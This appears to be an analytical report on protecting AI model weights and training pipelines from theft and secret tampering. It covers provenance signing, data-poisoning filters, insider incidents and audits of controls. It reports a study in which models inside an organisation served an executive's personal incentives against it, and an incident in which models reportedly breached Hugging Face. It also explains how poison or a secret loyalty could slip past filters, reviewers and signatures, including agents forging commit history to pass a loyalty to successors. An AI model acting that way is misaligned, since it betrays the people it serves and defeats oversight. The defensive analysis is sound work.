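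A model on this network could not serve the public directly. The authors expect that to matter less as AI companies get closer to automating their own research, because more of a model's value will then come from work inside the company. They argue that companies should start now because nobody can build a secure facility or redesign a chip in a few months. They aim for companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to, but they have not predicted that any company will.

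### Can a company hold off a determined state?

Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Nevo proposes that the US government pay for small pilot sites and then build full-scale ones, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo is also a senior author of Gekker and colleagues' paper, so the two opinions are not independent, and in the essay Nevo is arguing for public funding.

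The standard itself leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, and whether a company's certification of its own building is worth much. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated informally that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought US security clearances were too slow for the industry, which also employs many foreign engineers it could not replace. She also thought it would be extremely hard to move everyone to a remote site, because engineers don't want to live in the desert. Still, she argued that strong security could make an attack much more expensive, even if it could not guarantee that the attack would fail.

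The timetable may also be too slow. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive suggested that AI might build its successor within one or two years. If those forecasts are right, the models that most need SL5 could arrive before the facilities are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes this as likely on the default path.

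Official standards are also at an early stage. A July 2026 workshop by NIST, the US standards agency, included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written for NIST, is a first draft on data-centre threats and gaps in protection, with comments due by late September.

A company on its own probably can't count on stopping a state that makes stealing the company's model a top priority. It can still defeat many weaker attackers, and a hardware cap may force even a strong attacker to use slower or riskier methods, such as sending someone into the building. The controls are therefore worth building, but they don't justify promising that the weights are safe from every government.

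A reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong later questioned whether security strong enough to stop state attackers would be good for the world, since it might make an AI race feel safer to join and so make a long pause in development harder to achieve. The reviewer still thought that preventing theft was probably worthwhile.

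## Which controls keep models and data from being changed in secret?

Limits on outbound data transfers and encrypted storage guard against theft, but not against an insider who edits a training file in place. To catch such edits, a developer needs a provenance record, a signed record of the data, code and people that produced a given checkpoint. It also needs machines configured to run only models that have one.

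### Following one model from data to release

Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a model on 10,000 files of sample conversations. A full set of controls would work roughly like this:

1. A program computes a hash of each file, which serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long however big the file is.
2. The program writes all the file names and hashes into one list, called a manifest, and the head of the data team signs it. The dataset is now fixed.
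3. One engineer proposes the training code and settings, and a second reads and approves them. The approval names the hashes of the code, the settings and the manifest.
4. The training system checks those hashes and trains the model. It then signs a record that links them to the hash of the finished checkpoint.
5. Evaluators test the checkpoint together with its system prompt, and their signed report names the hashes of both.
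6. The machines that serve customers load only the checkpoint and prompt named in that report.

To sign the manifest, the head of the data team uses a secret key to compute a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has edited the manifest since. Forging the code without the secret key should be infeasible, but that depends on the underlying mathematics. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, so a developer that will rely on its records for years should use those standards to sign them.

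### Changing one file, one setting and one prompt

Now suppose an insider tries to alter this model without approval.

| What the insider changes | Where the change is caught | What the insider would need to get through |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in one data file | The training system finds that the file's hash doesn't match the signed manifest | The data team's signing key, and a new approval that names the new manifest |
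| The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights | The training system finds that the settings don't match the approved hash | A second engineer's approval |
| One line of the system prompt | The serving machines find that the evaluators' report names a different prompt | A new signed report from the evaluators |

The learning rate is less secure than it appears in the table, because the check happens only when training starts. Someone with write access to the training machines could alter the code after that. Former colleagues accuse the ByteDance intern of tampering with the learning rate.

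Hashes are of little help during training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The developer could instead save the weights at every step, along with the batch of data and the random numbers used, and an auditor could later repeat any step to check that it gave the same result. If the weights fill one terabyte, saving them at 100,000 steps would take up 100 petabytes. Keeping one snapshot in a thousand would cut that to 100 terabytes, and the auditor could replay the steps between two snapshots.

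Replaying part of a training run proves something only if the same inputs always give the same weights, which they usually don't. Banerjee and Aarne want research into training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) offers some evidence of how hard that might be. It studies quantisation, a much simpler calculation that shrinks a model by rounding its weights. Using only the information that publishers gave for four models, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files exactly. When they added two missing details, one of them a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of eight files matched on one type of processor and five of eight on another. So most of the differences had causes they could find and remove. Training will probably be harder to reproduce, because it involves far more arithmetic, spread over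 thousands of chips.

A developer that signs only the weights gets no warning when someone edits the system prompt, because the weights have not changed. Both unapproved edits to Grok's prompt would have passed such a check. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign only some of the files in a release, and people keep editing templates and settings after signing. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs would have prevented the attack the paper studies, but that practice is rare on open model sites.

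### Checking the model when it loads

Many systems lack the sixth step of the example. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on a cluster of machines. KServe usually downloads the weights from a storage address each time it starts a copy of the model, and doesn't check them against anything. If an intruder has replaced the file at that address, KServe starts up normally and serves the replacement.

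Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, has proposed a fix in which the operator writes the expected hash into the deployment instructions, and the program that downloads the weights stops if they don't match it. Hashing the file as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, while reading it again to hash it after the download added up to 53 per cent. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin described it.

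A check at loading time can't detect later changes to the weights. In Kliukovkin's design, another program with access to the same storage could alter the weights after they passed the check, and restarting only the model server would not repeat it. That is a reason to check served models periodically as well. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have hardware enforce these periodic checks, presumably because a compromised machine could report the right hash while running the wrong model.

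Repeated checks add more time than the 0.1 per cent figure suggests, because there is no slow download to mask them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes hashing on ordinary processors at every stage as impractical for models that can exceed a terabyte, and proposes using the AI chips instead. Each round of fine-tuning or compression also produces a new file that needs a new hash and signature. A developer with hundreds of experimental checkpoints may reasonably sign only those that could reach customers or be used to train another model.

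### What gets through a perfect chain

Every check in the example compares a file with an approved version. If the approved version was already bad, all the checks pass.

If someone poisons data before the program hashes it, the manifest can only confirm that the poisoned data hasn't changed since. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want records to start at collection, with the web address and time of collection for each page. For text written by AI, the record should name the model that wrote it, because a model can pass hidden traits through harmless-looking text to another model built from the same base model. They also recommend more scrutiny of data bought from suppliers, though they say that ways for suppliers to prove their data is clean still need research.

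These records help an investigator trace poison after somebody finds it. Finding it is mostly up to the filters, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good those would have to be. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in all, are enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of the poison, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much:

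287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens, or about 0.00029 per cent of the training data.

They conclude that even extremely accurate filters let through enough poisoned documents to compromise a model. A more hopeful reading is that the filter forces the attacker to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250, which gives defenders many more chances to notice. But the calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through. An attacker who has read the filter's code could write documents that all get past it, and the 99.9 per cent figure would no longer apply.

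For this reason Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret and to require several people to approve any change to them. They would also divide the filters among separate teams, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They concede that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in the few people who understand it. Developers could also plant canaries, which are known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If the canaries get through, somebody may have tampered with the filter. But canaries resemble poison the developer already knows about, so a filter that catches them may still miss new kinds.

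Requiring a second person to approve changes to code and settings doesn't work if that person is careless. An engineer who clicks "approve" without reading leaves the same record as one who spent an hour on the change. Such a reviewer could miss a change described as "tidy up config" that raises the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 in a file of several hundred settings. Although reviewers may resent it, a developer could measure how often they miss such changes by applying the canary method to them, submitting a few deliberately faulty changes and stopping any approved ones before they run.

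The signer may also be dishonest. Liu and Tsai explain that someone who plants a backdoor while compressing a model can still produce a valid signature for the result, because a signature shows who vouched for a file, not whether the file is good. The only way to test the signer's claim is to repeat the compression and compare the results.

Public logs make dishonest signing riskier. Under Sigstore, a free signing system, the signer can log in to an existing account instead of guarding a long-lived key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the system records the signature in a public log called Rekor. Account owners who check the log can find anything a thief has signed with their account. A dishonest signer who uses their own name leaves evidence that they can't easily disown, though customers may have been using the model for months before anyone finds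 it.

### How many developers sign their models?

Shared tools for signing models are recent. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of a free tool for signing models of any size or format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the tool, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. Google (2025) said the tool lets users verify that an application is running exactly the model its developers created. *Sentry* (2025) describes a similar system that authenticates datasets as well as models.

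OpenSSF later wrote a specification for the signature format and called it "just the first step". It still planned to add the sources of the training data, the model's version and the hardware used. Without those additions, a signature can show that a model hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, but gives little information about how the publisher made the model.

NVIDIA has gone furthest in public. It signs every model in its NGC catalogue and says that signing is built into its publishing process. Its serving software also automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums. However, users have to check the signature themselves in a separate step, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. If an intruder replaced both a file and its checksum, only the signature would reveal the change. Kliukovkin found that enforcement at the point of serving generally "remains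 manual", so customers may never check the signatures that publishers provide.

Many people who run models on their own computers download smaller, quantised copies, usually made by someone other than the developer, instead of the files the developer signed. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded collections of such copies in one popular format and found that 198 contained a usable model.

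| What Liu and Tsai looked for | Collections, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| The original weights and any calibration data were available | 148 |
| The description stated which version of the conversion software the publisher used | 19 |
| The publisher recorded everything needed to recreate the file exactly | 0 |

The zero is a little harsh because the file format has no field for some of the missing details, and Liu and Tsai recreated several files by working those details out. Ordinary software still does far better. In tests by the Debian project, which makes a free operating system, more than 96 per cent of packages came out identical when rebuilt. Two efforts to close the gap for AI are a draft internet standard for recording a model's history and ML-BOM, a format for listing a model's components. Liu and Tsai found that neither requires the publisher to tie the calibration data to the compressed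 file.

Signing is uncommon in ordinary code too, although programmers have had the tools for much longer. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, lets a programmer type any name as the author of a change, so only a signature ties the change to a person. *Claimed or Attested* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion recorded changes. Some of those signatures probably came from GitHub, which automatically signs changes that people make on its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) excluded these changes and those made by bots, and found that programmers had correctly signed only 9.65 per cent of the rest.

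These figures describe public code and models. The leading developers may be much stricter with their own checkpoints, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell.

### What "AI Integrity" proposes

*AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne's 2026 report, recommends that developers adopt most of the chain in the worked example, including signed checkpoints and approval by several people before a model goes into service. The logs should record who approved the release, what testing was done and how the model was meant to behave. For training data, the report adds storage that can be written to once but never overwritten, with copies in separate places and regular checks of their hashes. Developers would also log every filter and edit applied to the data, so that an investigator could later find the step at which it was poisoned.

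Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to prove to customers which model and system prompt are in use, and which published statement of intended behaviour the developer used in training. Such proof would be very useful to a bank or a ministry, which now has to take the developer's word.

They don't expect companies to do all this unprompted, because many of the measures slow down research, and they make four recommendations to the US government.

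One control is a programme of mock attacks. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, while specialist companies, given some initial access, would try to poison a model. The report separates the two jobs because few people are good at both. The specialist companies would work on a copy of the training system, because damage to a real run could cost millions, though the report admits that this makes the test less realistic. One or two developers would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for large federal contractors. The programme is based on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which NSA staff used publicly available tools to show how poorly the US military had defended its networks.

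The report also recommends that NIST write voluntary standards that extend RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5 to cover integrity, which RAND left out. The remaining recommendations are a centre where AI companies and security agencies share warnings about attacks, with legal protection for companies that report data poisoning, and three new government research programmes on detecting tampering, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

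The proposals seem sensible, but some are much closer to ready for use than others. Banerjee says in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that the ordinary security measures need little new research and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt them. That is convincing for signatures, logs and two-person approval, which other industries already use, but much less so for verifying a training run while it happens, which *AI Integrity* itself lists as unsolved.

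### Executives who can choose the approvers

An executive who wants to change a model may not have to get around any of these controls. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders often have the authority to override security rules, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the people who review it. Junior engineers have more direct access to the data and weights, but an executive can tell them how to use that access.

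Banerjee proposes controls on a company's decision to replace its main model. Several independent teams would have to sign off, a permanent record would show what they approved, and outside auditors would regularly review past decisions. Replacing the main model is expensive and affects many teams, so Banerjee thinks that even without these controls, a company is unlikely to adopt one team's model without broad agreement.

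Requiring several teams to approve a change works best against a middle manager. It works less well against a chief executive, who can appoint the heads of those teams and replace any who refuse. It still helps, because more people have to know about the change and any of them might report it. It would help more if approvers from the safety or security team reported to the board and the chief executive could not dismiss them unilaterally.

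Banerjee guesses that the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into service is to combine the loyalty with a real improvement and let colleagues choose the model on its merits. Each approver would then give a valid signature in good faith. A second team could try to reproduce the improvement from the approved data and code and treat any difference in the results as suspicious, but for a large model that might cost as much as the original training.

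Outside auditors don't depend on the executive for promotion, but they may depend on the company for their fee, and they usually see only what the company shows them. Enron, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a warning about concentrated power, had a famous accounting firm auditing its books. Auditors of an AI company would need the right to choose which records to inspect and to speak to staff in private. They would also need the skill to recognise a suspicious training run, which few people outside the leading companies have.

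A log that exposes tampering is fairly easy to build. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so deleting or editing an old entry breaks the link to the entries after it. An executive who controlled the logging machine could order staff to recompute the whole log. But if the company sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, the recomputed log won't match the auditor's hash. The hash is only 64 characters long and doesn't reveal the log's contents.

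The log can't record work that bypasses it. An executive could have a loyal team train a model on separate machines. That model would have no provenance record, so the serving machines would not run it until somebody granted an exception, which the log would record. Anyone with power over the executive could then demand an explanation, but the log is a weak restraint on a person who already controls the board or expects to be beyond accountability before anybody reads it.

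Letting more people read the important files may be an easier way to protect them from secret changes. Banerjee considers it implausible that an executive could write a loyalty into the system prompt in plain words, because too many people would see it. Banerjee suggests that the alignment team and the company's internal red team should at least be able to read the prompt and its history, and that named owners should have to approve changes. Integrity and confidentiality conflict here, because wider read access makes tampering with the prompt more likely to be noticed but, for the weights, adds people who could steal them.

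An AI model acting as the independent reviewer should not count as a check on an executive it reports to, even though it can't be bribed or fired. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) placed eight leading models inside an organisation with a human supervisor. The results suggest that the models acted to serve the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the organisation's expense. Nobody had trained a secret loyalty into them, and their position in the reporting structure was apparently enough to cause this behaviour.

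### AI agents that write the code

AI agents now write much of the code in the training pipeline, which gives them an insider's access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, observe that US government definitions of an insider include people who cause harm by mistake. An agent would therefore fit the definition whether it was scheming or confused. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover agents.

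Pistillo and colleagues caution that misbehaviour in laboratory tests doesn't prove that models will behave the same way in real use. But OpenAI's models did breach Hugging Face in July 2026, inadvertently according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Instructions about what an agent may do evidently can't replace a system that blocks all other actions.

An agent needs its own identity. If it works through an engineer's account, the log records everything under the engineer's name, and nobody can later tell which of the two changed a data file. The agent also inherits the engineer's permissions, including many it doesn't need. With a separate account, the developer can see what the agent did and shut it off without locking out the engineer. The log should also name the person who gave the agent its task, because otherwise an insider could use the agent to hide their own involvement.

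An agent's permissions should be narrow and temporary. An agent fixing a bug in the program that loads training data, for example, needs to read that program, propose a change and run it on a small sample. It doesn't need to write to the real dataset, use a signing key, edit the logs or change the rules on who must approve what, and its access can end when the task does. But an agent that has to stop and ask for permission every few minutes saves much less labour, and engineers will be tempted to give it broad access so that they can get on with something else.

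Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents in the particular job they will do, monitoring them continuously and specifying in advance what behaviour would lead them to lose access. Agents are easier to vet than people in one respect, because a developer can put the same agent through a tempting situation thousands of times before deploying it. However, a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

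Permission to alter a successor's training deserves the most caution. Banerjee rates agents that do AI research as the riskiest route to a secret loyalty. An insider who plants one by hand has to do it again for every new model and risks getting caught each time. If an agent can pass the loyalty on to its successors, the insider only has to succeed once. Banerjee expects a sensible attacker to wait until agents can do this easily, and lists forging the history of code changes among the skills such an agent would need. Signed changes would make that forgery much harder, as long as the agent can't access anyone else's signing key.

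An agent, like an engineer, should not approve its own changes, because whatever led it to write a fault may also lead it to accept the fault. A second copy of the same model is hardly a better reviewer, since it has identical weights and is likely to miss the same bugs. If two engineers each miss one planted bug in five and make their mistakes independently, both will miss only one in 25. Two copies of a model with the same individual miss rate may still both miss nearly one in five. Any backdoor that makes the model ignore certain faults would also be present in both copies.

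A model from a different company would probably make a better first reviewer, because it is less likely to share the same backdoor. For changes to training code, data or the approval rules themselves, a human other than the one who gave the agent its task should still make the final decision. Otherwise one engineer could satisfy a two-person rule alone by telling an agent to write a harmful change and then approving it.

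## Which controls worked in the recorded cases?

No public case shows a real thief encountering an egress limit on weights, a confidential-computing chip or a signed provenance record. The arguments for these controls may be good, but nobody outside the companies can check them against events. The recorded cases mostly tested older measures, such as logs, reviews, expiry dates and decisions about who gets access.

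The table compares 14 cases with enough public detail. It leaves out distillation, which went through the services that developers offer their customers, and anything that happened during a test.

| Case | Asset | Actor's permitted access | Control in place | First warning | Delay before discovery | Limited or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA weights | Unknown; perhaps an approved researcher | Case-by-case approval, licence | Public download link | Days at most | Takedown notices; copies kept spreading |
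| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights | Employee of an approved customer | Choice of customers, watermark | Users recognised the answers | Days | Leak traced to a customer; no copies recovered |
| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | Chip and software documents | Reading them for work | Transfer monitoring, logs, badge checks | Google noticed a late upload | 19 months | Access suspended; FBI seized devices |
| xAI (Li), 2025, alleged | Confidential files | Files open to him in his job | Not public | Not public | About three weeks | Not public |
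| OpenAI (Alfozan), 2026, alleged | Private conversations | None for that room | Room rules, cameras elsewhere | Staff found the recorder | Two days | Recorder found; contents not public |
| ByteDance, 2024, disputed | Training runs | An intern's access to training machines | Login records | Runs kept failing | Up to two months (company) or five (colleagues) | One project reloaded clean weights |
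| xAI, February 2025 | System prompt | Editing the prompt | None that stopped a lone edit | Users | Not public | Instruction removed |
| xAI, May 2025 | System prompt | Not public; probably an employee's | Review process | Users | Hours | Prompt fixed within about 21 hours |
| Microsoft, 2020–23 | 38 TB of files, including models | Full control for anyone with the link | Expiry date, secret scanner | Own scanner, wrongly dismissed; then Wiz | 20 to 35 months | Link revoked in two days |
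| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Models and datasets | Whatever each exposed token allowed | Access tokens | Lasso's researcher | Not known | Many tokens revoked the same day |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Users' stored credentials | None | Separate store for secrets | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | Not public | Its own tokens revoked |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Training instructions and data | Reading, and sometimes editing, for anyone with a link | None beyond the link | Reporters | Not known | Not public |
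| Mercor, 2026 | A supplier's data, perhaps its customers' too | None | Ordinary credentials | Not public | Not public | Malicious code removed |
| Anthropic (Mythos), 2026, reported | Use of a restricted model | A contractor's credentials | Short list of customers, unpublished address | Reporters, as far as is public | Under three weeks | No report that weights left |

### How well did each control do?

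A control can fail to stop a theft and still help catch the thief, so the next table gives a separate grade for each of four jobs. "Good" means the control usually did the job when it had the chance. A dash means that no case tested the control on that job or that the control isn't meant to do it. Most grades rest on two or three cases, so one more case could easily change them.

| Control | Preventing | Detecting | Limiting damage | Identifying the culprit |
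|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving who receives the weights | Poor | – | Poor | Mixed |
| Letting people use a model without giving them the weights | Mixed | – | Good | – |
| Logs and monitoring | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Badges and cameras | Poor | Poor | – | Good |
| Review before a change | Poor | – | – | – |
| Expiry dates and secret scanning | Poor | Mixed | Poor | – |
| Revoking access | – | – | Good for later harm, poor for existing copies | – |
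| Reloading a clean copy | – | – | Good for tampering | – |
| Egress limits, confidential computing, signed provenance | – | – | – | – |

Keeping the weights in-house looks like the most encouraging control for limiting damage. Meta and Mistral handed out files and could not get them back, whereas the people who reportedly gained access to Mythos could only send it questions until Anthropic cut them off. The comparison is a little unfair because there is no report that anyone in the Mythos group tried to get the weights.

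### Logs identified people after the damage

Google's logs contained Ding's uploads from the beginning, and ByteDance's login records reportedly narrowed the search to two people, but the logs didn't stop either incident. Outside researchers set off Anthropic's monitoring when they tested its business systems in October 2026, but they were already inside by then.

Google also automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled to China and told staff to report remote work from abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022, in the middle of his year of uploads, and he uploaded more files from there in December 2023. Prosecutors did not explain what the limit covered, but it evidently did not block uploads to a personal cloud account.

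Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The engineer still kept it up for 19 months, so someone trained to steal might last longer.

Even with good logs, it can take time to establish what someone took. In March 2024, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* put the number of files at more than 500, and the February 2025 indictment put it at more than 1,000. Prosecutors may simply have widened their definition, but a developer deciding how to respond to a theft would want the right number in the first week.

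Older research found much the same pattern. The *Insider Threat Study*, by the US Secret Service and CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined insider incidents from 1996 to 2002. One volume covers 23 incidents in banking and finance, and another covers 49 acts of sabotage in sectors such as telecommunications, banking and government.

| | Banking and finance | Sabotage |
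|---|---|---|
| System logs helped identify the insider | 74% | 70% |
| People outside the security staff detected the incident | 61% | 71% |
| Customers detected it | 35% | 24% |
| The insider still had authorised access at the time | 78% | 43% |

In banking, auditing or monitoring caught only 22 per cent of the insiders. Most saboteurs went unnoticed until data looked wrong or a system stopped working.

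The log figures probably overstate how often logs identify culprits. The researchers recorded each insider's age, job and motive, which required knowing who the person was, so the 70 per cent is a share of solved cases. The sample would leave out an insider who wiped the logs and was never identified, and 76 per cent of the saboteurs had tried to hide their identity or their actions. "Logs identify culprits" is still a fair summary of both the AI cases and the older ones, but only for culprits who were eventually caught.

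### Who noticed?

The source of the first effective warning is publicly known for 12 of the 14 AI cases. In eight, the warning came from users, reporters, security researchers or a public download link. It came from colleagues in two cases, at OpenAI and ByteDance, and from the company's own monitoring in the other two, at Google and Hugging Face. Microsoft's exposed link is counted as Wiz's discovery because Microsoft's scanner had already found it, but someone dismissed the alert.

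Luck also helped. ByteDance's team reportedly found the altered code while fixing something else. CERT describes a similar case in which an administrator who was afraid of losing his job hid code that would have wiped critical data on more than 70 servers on his birthday. A programming error stopped it from running. He then allegedly corrected the error and set the code to run on his next birthday, but another administrator found it a few months before that date while investigating a fault that seemed unrelated.

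Users have caught most of the recorded AI incidents, but they mainly notice obvious problems. A Grok user sees the chatbot bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, just as a bank's customer sees that money is missing. Users would not notice a backdoor with an obscure trigger or a secret loyalty that appears in a few conversations, so they would be of little use against the attacks that matter most for alignment.

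Colleagues might be better at detecting insiders. Somebody other than the insider knew at least part of the plan in 85 per cent of the banking cases and 31 per cent of the sabotage cases, and 80 per cent of the saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried somebody. The banking figure should be treated with caution because most of the people who knew were accomplices or stood to gain.

A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. In one of the banking cases, a currency trader had written much of the software his bank used to record and audit trades, and he used it to hide illegal ones. Auditors raised concerns with the only person they could, a supervisor who managed both them and the trader. The supervisor told them to stop, for fear the trader would quit. An AI company whose safety reviewers report to the head of the project they review would have the same problem.

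Another insider told the researchers that he avoided the end of each month, quarter and year, when audits were most likely. Developers can deal with this fairly easily by checking hashes, logs and the weights in use at random times.

### Revoking access works only if it covers every way in

None of the AI cases in the table involves a former employee breaking back in, so the evidence on such break-ins comes from elsewhere, and it is discouraging. In the sabotage study, 59 per cent of the insiders had already left. In 26 per cent of all cases, the employer had never disabled the insider's access, and in another 31 per cent the insider attacked after the employer had disabled it.

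One organisation closed a dismissed administrator's account straight away but forgot to close his remote connection through the firewall and change the master password. He put the system out of action for three days. Of the 26 victim organisations for which the U.S. Secret Service and CERT had information, 65 per cent had not changed shared passwords when someone left.

These incidents are more than 20 years old, and companies now have software that closes many accounts at once. But AI developers have more kinds of credentials that they can forget to revoke. An engineer may have put access tokens in scripts, created signed links to storage, and given keys to agents that keep running after the engineer's own login is closed. Microsoft could not list the signed links its employees had created.

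Revocation limited later harm in the AI cases. Microsoft's link and many of the exposed Hugging Face tokens stopped working within days of a warning. But revocation recovered nothing that someone might already have copied. Ding's case comes closest to an exception. Google collected his work laptop and phone on 4 January 2024, the FBI took his other devices two days later, and on 13 January it got a warrant for the contents of both cloud accounts. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files on, so the authorities may have reached every copy. If so, it helped that he had stored them with Google's own cloud service, where investigators could easily get them with an American warrant. They could not have done the same with copies held by a foreign intelligence service.

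Tampering is easier to reverse than copying if a clean original exists. xAI restored Grok's prompt within a day, and an engineer at ByteDance reportedly fixed one project by downloading its language model again. But insiders can plan ahead to prevent recovery. One administrator in CERT's files persuaded his company to centralise its critical manufacturing programs, planted code to destroy them, and sabotaged the backups. In another case, the lead developer held the only copy of an application's source code and wiped it after a demotion, and the company needed several months to recover it. Nobody who can edit a checkpoint should therefore be able to edit its backup.

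### Review failed when one person could go around it

xAI's May 2025 incident is the clearest AI example, because xAI itself said that someone had circumvented its review. One case doesn't prove much, but CERT's research has more. Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008), in *Spotlight On*, looked at 15 insiders who used programming techniques, out of more than 200 in their database. In all 15 cases, they concluded, proper controls on changes might have exposed the tampering before the code went into use.

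Some of the victims already had software that recorded every code change, but either it let one person release a change without a second person's approval or nobody read the record. A manager at a state agency disabled the line of code that alerted the security office whenever somebody used a certain function, and committed fraud for more than two years. A programmer used the boss's computer and username to submit sabotaged code. Only two of the 15 perpetrators were employed as programmers, so an AI developer can't tell from job titles who is able to change its training code.

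This carries over to AI fairly directly, since training code is software too. The weak point is testing. Cappelli and colleagues recommend that independent testers check every change to a critical system before release. Testers can catch a billing program that gives the wrong total, but they are much less likely to notice that a change to a data filter will make next month's model favour somebody.

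Review can also fail when nobody goes around it, as may have happened with Grok's July 2025 update.

### What inspectors found at the NSA

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents in less than a year, ending in 2013. The agency responded with 40 measures called Secure-the-Net, including a rule that people enter data centres and machine rooms in pairs. In June 2015, it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

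The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) gives the results of visits to four sites, where inspectors checked seven measures that dealt with administrators and other highly privileged users.

| Measure | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| New model for administrators' access levels | Effective |
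| Counting the administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial: unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partial: some high-risk users not covered |
| Monitoring what privileged users do | Not effective: some users not covered |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective: numbers rose |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective: numbers rose |

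NSA officials could not show how many privileged users they had started with, because the spreadsheet containing the figure no longer existed. They removed some users' privileges, made them reapply, and reported the work complete in July 2013, but the number of privileged users then rose. The list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted before the leak, so the agency asked everyone to apply again, counted the requests, and declared a reduction from an estimate it could not support. In some instances, officials wrote the internal report on a measure after declaring it complete.

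The Department of Defense Inspector General's audit tested whether the NSA had put the controls in place, not whether they stopped anyone. The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and that no single tactic could remove the threat. The Inspector General agreed that the measures had reduced some of the risk. Government Executive (2017) reports that the audit was secret until a freedom-of-information request led to its release. The public version is heavily redacted.

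A few sets of weights are easier to count and guard than an intelligence agency's entire archive, but in most other respects the NSA had an advantage over AI developers, including vetted staff, guarded buildings and a deadline from its own director. Since even the NSA could report a control as finished when the racks behind the door were unlocked, a developer's announcement that it requires two people to approve access to weights is rather weak evidence that it does. An outside inspector could start by asking how many accounts could read the weights a year ago and how many can now.

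### Bribed contractors at Coinbase

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revealed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support agents to hand over customers' personal data. Weiss and Roberts (2025) call it the biggest security incident in the company's history. The agents needed to see customer records to do their jobs, so a system that checked only their permissions would have given them access.

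At least some of the copying in the Coinbase breach left no file transfer to detect. Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase data breach linked to bribed Indian support staff at TaskUs*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that the breach came to light in January when someone caught an employee of TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, photographing a computer screen. A class-action complaint described by Fortune (2025) alleges that the criminals paid $200 a picture and that one agent sometimes took 200 in a day. It also alleges that team leaders and operations managers took part. If they did, requiring a supervisor's approval would not have helped.

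The Coinbase breach affected 69,461 people, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase delayed revealing data breach that may cost up to $400M*. SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) reports that the breach affected under 1 per cent of the customers who trade in a given month and was expected to cost $180 million to $400 million. That is roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per victim, many times the alleged price of a photograph.

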